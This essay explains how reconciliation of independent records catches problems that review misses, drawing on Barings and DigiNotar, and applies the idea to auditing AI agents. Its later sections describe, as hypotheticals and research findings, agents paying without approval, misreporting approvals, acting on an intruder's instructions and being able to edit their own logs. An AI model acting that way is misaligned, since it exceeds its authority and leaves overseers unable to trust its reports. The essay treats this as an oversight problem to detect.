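Renewal dates can also do harm if too many fall at once. A manager who might call the supplier about a single grant probably won't if 300 are due on December 31. Spreading the dates over the year would help without adding work.

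#### Independent reviewers

A second reviewer helps only if the two judge separately. If each misses 20% of bad grants, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 4%. If the second copies the first, they will still miss 20%. In the system that Bohn describes, reviewers can see each other's decisions, and only the last one counts. A less careful reviewer can therefore override a careful colleague's refusal by approving the same user later. The company would do better to hide the first decision from the second reviewer and send any disagreement to a third.

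Independence also depends on what a reviewer stands to gain. A manager who depends on a supplier should explain why an exemption is needed, but someone else should decide whether the supplier's conduct justifies it. The AI companies have a similar conflict of interest. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that they help decide which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities. They have the technical knowledge to judge misuse, but they also sell the product, and refusing a security firm access can put it at a disadvantage to its competitors. The US government's part in Specialized Access adds a second judge, although the government may favour organisations it already knows.

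#### Event triggers

A yearly review can leave a takeover undiscovered for months, so some events justify an immediate check: new owners, new bank details, a request for wider access, a login from a new device or a report of a leaked key. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic committed to watch for leaked credentials, particularly from exempted organisations, and to investigate and act within 30 days if it learned of a change that materially weakened its case for the safeguards. Thirty days is reasonable for a review of the whole system but far too long for a single stolen key, which the company should cancel before it investigates.

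Triggers also leave reviewers with fewer routine decisions. Software can check every day whether a contract has expired, a company has left the official register or a login key meets the current standard. Reviewers could then spend their time on conduct, which requires reading what the account has done and judging whether it fits the reason for the grant.

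## What does reconciliation catch that review misses?

Reviewers who sample payments or re-verify accounts have to judge whether activity looks right. Reconciliation starts with a simpler check of whether two independently kept records of the same activity match. The company investigates every mismatch, so it can reconcile an account even if no reviewer reads its payments.

The most familiar form is the bank reconciliation. A business keeps its own list of money paid in and out and regularly compares it with the bank's statement. A cheque that nobody has cashed yet appears only in the business's list, while a bank charge may appear only on the statement. Most mismatches have harmless explanations like these, but a payment on the statement that nobody at the business recorded may be theft.

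Companies also use a three-way match before they pay a supplier. Suppose a company orders 100 chairs at $50 each, its warehouse records that 80 arrived, and the supplier sends an invoice for 100. The invoice agrees with the order but not with the warehouse's receipt, so the company pays $4,000 instead of $5,000 and asks about the other 20 chairs. To be paid for all 100, a dishonest supplier would need someone in the warehouse to record chairs that never arrived.

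### Why it works for exempted accounts

An honest payment with a high risk score still matches if it has an approved order. The account's reputation doesn't affect the comparison, just as it doesn't affect identity-blind scoring.

Mismatches among honest payments can also be much rarer than false alerts. Suppose that one honest payment in 200 fails to match at first, usually because the bank processes it late, and that one in 5,000 still fails to match a day later. The fifty trusted suppliers' 6,000 daily payments would then leave about 1.2 false mismatches a day, compared with 120 false alerts from the checker. If 1 supplier payment in 100,000 is bad, and no bad payment has an approved order, the chance that a remaining mismatch is bad is

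0.00001 ÷ (0.00001 + 0.0002) = 0.048

About 1 in 21 reconciliation alerts about these suppliers is correct, compared with only 1 in 2,200 risk alerts. The suppliers' low rate of fraud is therefore a much weaker reason to exempt them from reconciliation than from risk alerts.

### The procedure

1. Choose records that different people or systems keep. If one person can change both, their agreement proves little.
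2. Choose a matching key, such as an order number that appears in both records, and a tolerance, the largest difference in amount or time that still counts as a match.
3. Match the entries one by one. Each order can match only one payment, or a thief could send an approved payment twice.
4. List what is left over in each direction: payments without an order, and orders without a payment.
5. Give every mismatch to someone who cannot alter either record, and set a deadline. Someone who could edit the records could close the case by making them agree.

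### One day of a supplier's payments

Suppose an exempted supplier uses an AI agent to send its payments. The supplier's managers approve payments in a system the agent can read but not change. The agent keeps a log of its actions, and the bank keeps its own statement. One day, the managers approve 120 payments totaling $120,000. The bank also makes 120 payments, so someone who compared only the counts would find nothing wrong.

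| Approved order | Agent's log | Bank statement | Payments | Total | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 117 | $117,250 | Normal payments |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1 | $18,400 | The agent paid without approval |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 | $1,150 | Logging failed, or someone else sent the payment |
| No | No | Yes | 1 | $6,200 | A thief used the supplier's login directly |
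| Yes | Yes | No | 1 | $900 | The payment is late or failed, or the agent never sent it |
| Yes | No | No | 1 | $700 | The agent has not carried out the order |

The agent made the $18,400 payment without approval. The payment appears in both the agent's log and the bank statement, so comparing those two records would not expose it. The company has to compare one of them with the approved orders to find it.

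The $1,150 payment is missing only from the log, so comparing the orders with the bank statement would not reveal a problem. The money went where the managers intended, but the company now knows that the log is incomplete or that something other than the agent can send payments.

The $6,200 payment appears only on the bank statement, so someone who compared just the agent's log with the approved orders would miss it.

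The company also has to match individual payments because totals can hide part of the problem. The bank paid out $143,000, or $23,000 more than the managers approved. But the payments without approval add up to $24,600. The difference between the totals is smaller because two approved payments, worth $1,600 together, did not go out.

With 0.5% random sampling, reviewers took an average of 18.5 days to find an intruder who sent 12 bad payments a day. If nobody had approved those payments, a daily reconciliation would list all 12 the next day.

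### Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 because of losses at its Singapore futures subsidiary, where Nick Leeson was both general manager and head trader. Barings had authorised him to profit from price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, a strategy its managers considered low-risk. Instead, he bet on the direction of Japanese markets and hid his losses in an account numbered 88888.

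On the day it was published, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, summarised for Parliament the findings of the official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). According to Hansard (1995), the parliamentary record, the hidden losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and had reached £827 million soon after the collapse.

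#### The missing account

The Independent reported that account 88888 did not appear on the monitoring reports sent to London and to outside auditors. *How Leeson's deceit went unchecked for months* (Gleeson, 1995) describes a confidential report for the bank's administrators. According to that report, the subsidiary's books listed 88888 as its own account for trading errors, but its staff believed it belonged to London. Leeson told them to shred the office copy of each statement and give him the other copy.

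The official inquiry found that some information about the account was nevertheless available in London, but that nobody analysed it. WatersTechnology's *Report Reveals Baring's Contac System Delivered Details Of Leeson's Trades*, citing a separate Singapore government report, adds that Baring Securities received daily details of margin calls on all the Singapore trades. A margin call is an exchange's demand for cash as security against losses. London's margin data therefore included the account's trades, even though its monitoring reports omitted the account.

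#### The reconciliations that failed

The most important failure concerned the cash that London sent to Singapore. The inquiry found that London did not independently check Leeson's requests or try to reconcile them with any known trading position. Managers generally believed they were lending the money to clients, but they did not ask why they had apparently lent clients more than £300 million against collateral of only about £31 million.

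London's settlements office could calculate how much margin its clients needed, and Leeson's office regularly asked for more than that. According to Gleeson, London seems to have assumed that the difference covered trades by Barings' Japanese securities business. But outside banks and other parts of the group already funded those trades. The unreconciled amount grew from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million on 24 February 1995.

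The London office could have investigated that difference without knowing about account 88888. According to The Independent, Singapore's inspectors also said that managers could have learned of the account "once they undertook any steps to investigate the position".

Leeson also defeated a check on the account's own balance. At the end of each month, he had false entries made that reduced its large deficit to an amount that genuine trading errors could explain, and he usually reversed them the next day. To balance the entries, the books showed money that other firms supposedly owed. When auditors asked about one such debt, supposedly owed by Spear Leeds Kellogg, they received a falsified confirmation. A confirmation sent directly by that firm would have been much harder to fake, and checking the balance mid-month might have exposed the real deficit.

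Finally, Barings should not have given Leeson a part in the investigation. Its treasurer, Tony Hawes, was still asking for a reconciliation of the client loans around the start of 1995, and the bank assigned it to Simon Jones, a regional operations director, and to Leeson himself. Leeson also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for his trades. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) notes that running both let him manipulate the number and details of his transactions. Barings' internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that he give up the back office, but the bank did not act.

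Leeson could mislead the Singapore exchange, but he could not edit its records. On 5 January 1995, the exchange asked Barings about a $100 million discrepancy in margin payments on account 88888, according to The Independent. When it got no adequate explanation, it wrote to Jones on 11 January. According to the National Library Board's *Collapse of Barings*, staff in Singapore did not connect the account with the discrepancy until 24 February. Barings went into administration two days later.

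The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that Barings sent $921 million from London to Singapore for margin calls between the start of January and 24 February. The group's recorded capital was about £350 million, so the Reserve Bank of Australia thought Barings might have survived if it had discovered the losses at the end of 1994.

### DigiNotar and Certificate Transparency

When a browser connects to google.com, it checks a certificate for evidence that the site belongs to Google. A certificate is a digitally signed statement that links a website's name to a cryptographic key. Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates, and a browser accepts one from any authority on its trusted list. In 2011, a Dutch authority called DigiNotar was on browsers' trusted lists, with standing approval to issue certificates for almost any site. Browsers would therefore accept a google.com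 certificate from DigiNotar even if Google had never asked for one.

An intruder broke into DigiNotar's network that summer and issued more than 500 false certificates. One, issued on 10 July, covered Google's sites. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it had found, but it missed the Google one and did not warn the public or browser makers. Someone then used that certificate to impersonate Google. The security company Fox-IT traced its use to about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran.

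An Iranian user exposed the certificate in late August after Google's Chrome browser displayed a warning. Chrome contained a short list of authorities that were allowed to vouch for Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. Browser makers soon removed DigiNotar from their trusted lists, and the company went bankrupt in September.

DigiNotar's own records were a poor basis for finding all the false certificates, because the intruder had controlled the servers that held many of its logs. Google knew which certificates it had requested, but there was no complete public record of what every authority had issued. Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency to create one, and published its technical specification in 2013. The system works as follows:

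1. A certificate authority submits each certificate to public logs that several organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate within a fixed time, commonly 24 hours.
3. The browser rejects a new certificate that lacks the required timestamps. Chrome has applied this rule to all publicly trusted authorities since 2018.
4. The owner of a website searches the logs for its name, or pays a service to do so, and compares the results with the certificates it requested.

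The logs are append-only. Each version of a log has a short mathematical fingerprint that depends on every entry. Anyone who has kept an earlier fingerprint can check that the log's operator has not changed or deleted older entries.

Under this system, the false Google certificate would either have failed in browsers for lack of a timestamp or appeared in a public log by about 11 July. Google could then have found it about seven weeks earlier. The system does not stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and it helps only if the website's owner checks the logs. It worked in September 2015, when Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had not requested. An authority owned by the security company Symantec had issued it, and Symantec said employees had created it during testing.

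### Comparing an AI agent's report with other records

An AI agent usually reports what it did when it finishes a task. A company can compare that report with the agent's approvals and the logs of the systems it used. The report is the weakest of these records because the agent wrote it. Suppose an agent has approval to correct a supplier's phone number and reports one change. If the database log shows that it also changed the supplier's bank details, someone should investigate, whether the agent made a mistake or followed an intruder's instructions.

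Agents' actions are harder to match than payments. A payment has an amount and an order number, but the approval for an agent's work may be a sentence such as "tidy up the supplier records". Nobody can say with confidence which of forty database changes that sentence covers. The company could give each approval a number and a list of permitted actions, and require the agent to attach the number to everything it does. Standing approvals would still be a problem, because if a user has approved almost any command in advance, almost every log entry will match.

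#### Can the agent change the log?

A log is independent of an agent only if the agent can't alter it, and the agent's settings may not make clear whether it can. *AuthorityLens* (Chen et al.) examined 599 possible outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace, and identified the smallest group of participants that could bring about each one. Under two settings of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, 279 outcomes required both the agent and a reviewer, who was the user in one setting and another AI model in the other. Under the "Full Access" setting, the agent could bring about all 599 alone.

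A company could include changing the log among the outcomes it tests. If the agent can do that alone under any setting in use, the log is not a reliable check on it. Having a second agent keep the log may not help, because Chen and colleagues found that the helper agents Codex creates have the same authority as the agent that created them. Two agents that can each edit the log provide less protection than one, because an intruder needs to manipulate only one of them. The study measured what agents could do, not how often they did it.

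#### What researchers have built and tested

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of AI assistants that were built around one user but came to affect other people. It covers research up to September 2026 and identifies 118 risks. Researchers had implemented or tested responses to 32 of these risks and had only proposed responses to another 70. The review found no response to the remaining 16.

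Of the 118 risks, 21 concerned authority and control of resources. Researchers have built several tools that would help with reconciliation, such as permission records that link an agent to its user and logs that show who authorized an action. But Chen, Lu and colleagues found no demonstrated response that reliably stops an invalid approval from leading to a consequential action. They describe tests in WeClawArena, a simulated environment where agents acting for different users work together. In one test, an invalid approval led to a booking, and in another, an attacker's false information ended up in a binding transaction. A task could appear successful despite an invalid approval along the way.

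This finding is limited to the published evidence, and more than half of the 58 studies were preprints. Such a response may still work. The finding also concerns prevention, whereas reconciliation usually finds an invalid action after it has happened. The review describes no test of how many invalid actions a later comparison of records would find.

The finding still affects how a company should reconcile an agent's work, because an invalid approval can look valid in the agent's own records. In the earlier example, one agent shortened an unconfirmed claim to "approved by the finance director". The $18,400 payment would match that note. The company should instead compare the payment with the approvals in the system the finance director uses to give them. If she never approved the payment, it will have no match there.

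Chen, Lu and colleagues suggest that assistants could check that the necessary approvals are still valid before taking an external action. This could prevent some harm that reconciliation would find too late, but they warn of more delays, more requests for approval and more stored information about the people involved. A company could also borrow an idea from Certificate Transparency and have its bank or database reject any agent action that lacks a receipt from an independent log. Even actions taken without approval would then leave a record.

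### When matching records hide a problem

Reconciliation can't detect a harmful action that an authorized person approved. If a purchasing manager takes a bribe to approve an inflated price, the order, receipt and invoice will all agree. To catch this, somebody has to ask whether the price was reasonable or whether the supplier should still be approved.

Records can also agree because they share a source. Suppose the payment company's order and payment systems both read suppliers' bank details from one file. If an intruder changes the details in that file, the order, the payment and the bank statement will all show the same wrong account. To catch the change, the company would need to compare the account number with a record the intruder could not reach, such as the signed contract. Similarly, if the agent downloads the bank statement for the person doing the reconciliation, a manipulated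 agent could alter it first.

Even a daily reconciliation may come too late. The Reserve Bank of Australia noted that Barings suffered a quarter of its eventual gross losses on a single day. The intruder at Cloudflare copied its support cases in just over three minutes. Payment limits and blocks on large exports protect better against such fast losses.

A generous tolerance lets a thief steal small amounts. If the average payment is $1,000 and the company ignores differences of up to 1%, a thief could add $10 to each of a supplier's 120 daily payments, stealing $1,200 a day, or $438,000 a year, without causing a mismatch. The company can detect the theft by adding up the differences it ignores. Accidental errors go in both directions and tend to cancel out. If they are independent and typically about $3 each, their daily total will usually be within about $33 of zero (3 × √120), so a total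 of $1,200 would stand out.

Staff can also start to exempt some of the mismatches that reconciliation finds. After seeing hundreds of harmless late payments, they may write a rule that closes such cases automatically, or they may stop looking at mismatches from a supplier whose records are always untidy. If a thief then used that supplier's account, nobody would check the resulting mismatches.

Cloudflare had a related problem with Certificate Transparency. In September 2025, it learned that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of one of Cloudflare's best-known services. The first dated from February 2024. Cloudflare admitted its monitoring had not alerted it to certificates for IP addresses, and said it had not turned on alerts for all its domains because there were too many to review by hand.

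A company can let software close a mismatch caused by a late payment once the missing entry arrives, because the records then agree. Any other rule for closing mismatches is an exemption and needs an owner, an expiry date and random checks of the cases it closes. Someone outside the team should also see the total value of open mismatches and the age of the oldest. At Barings, those two figures would have shown a gap that had lasted almost 14 months and grown to nearly 14 times its original size.
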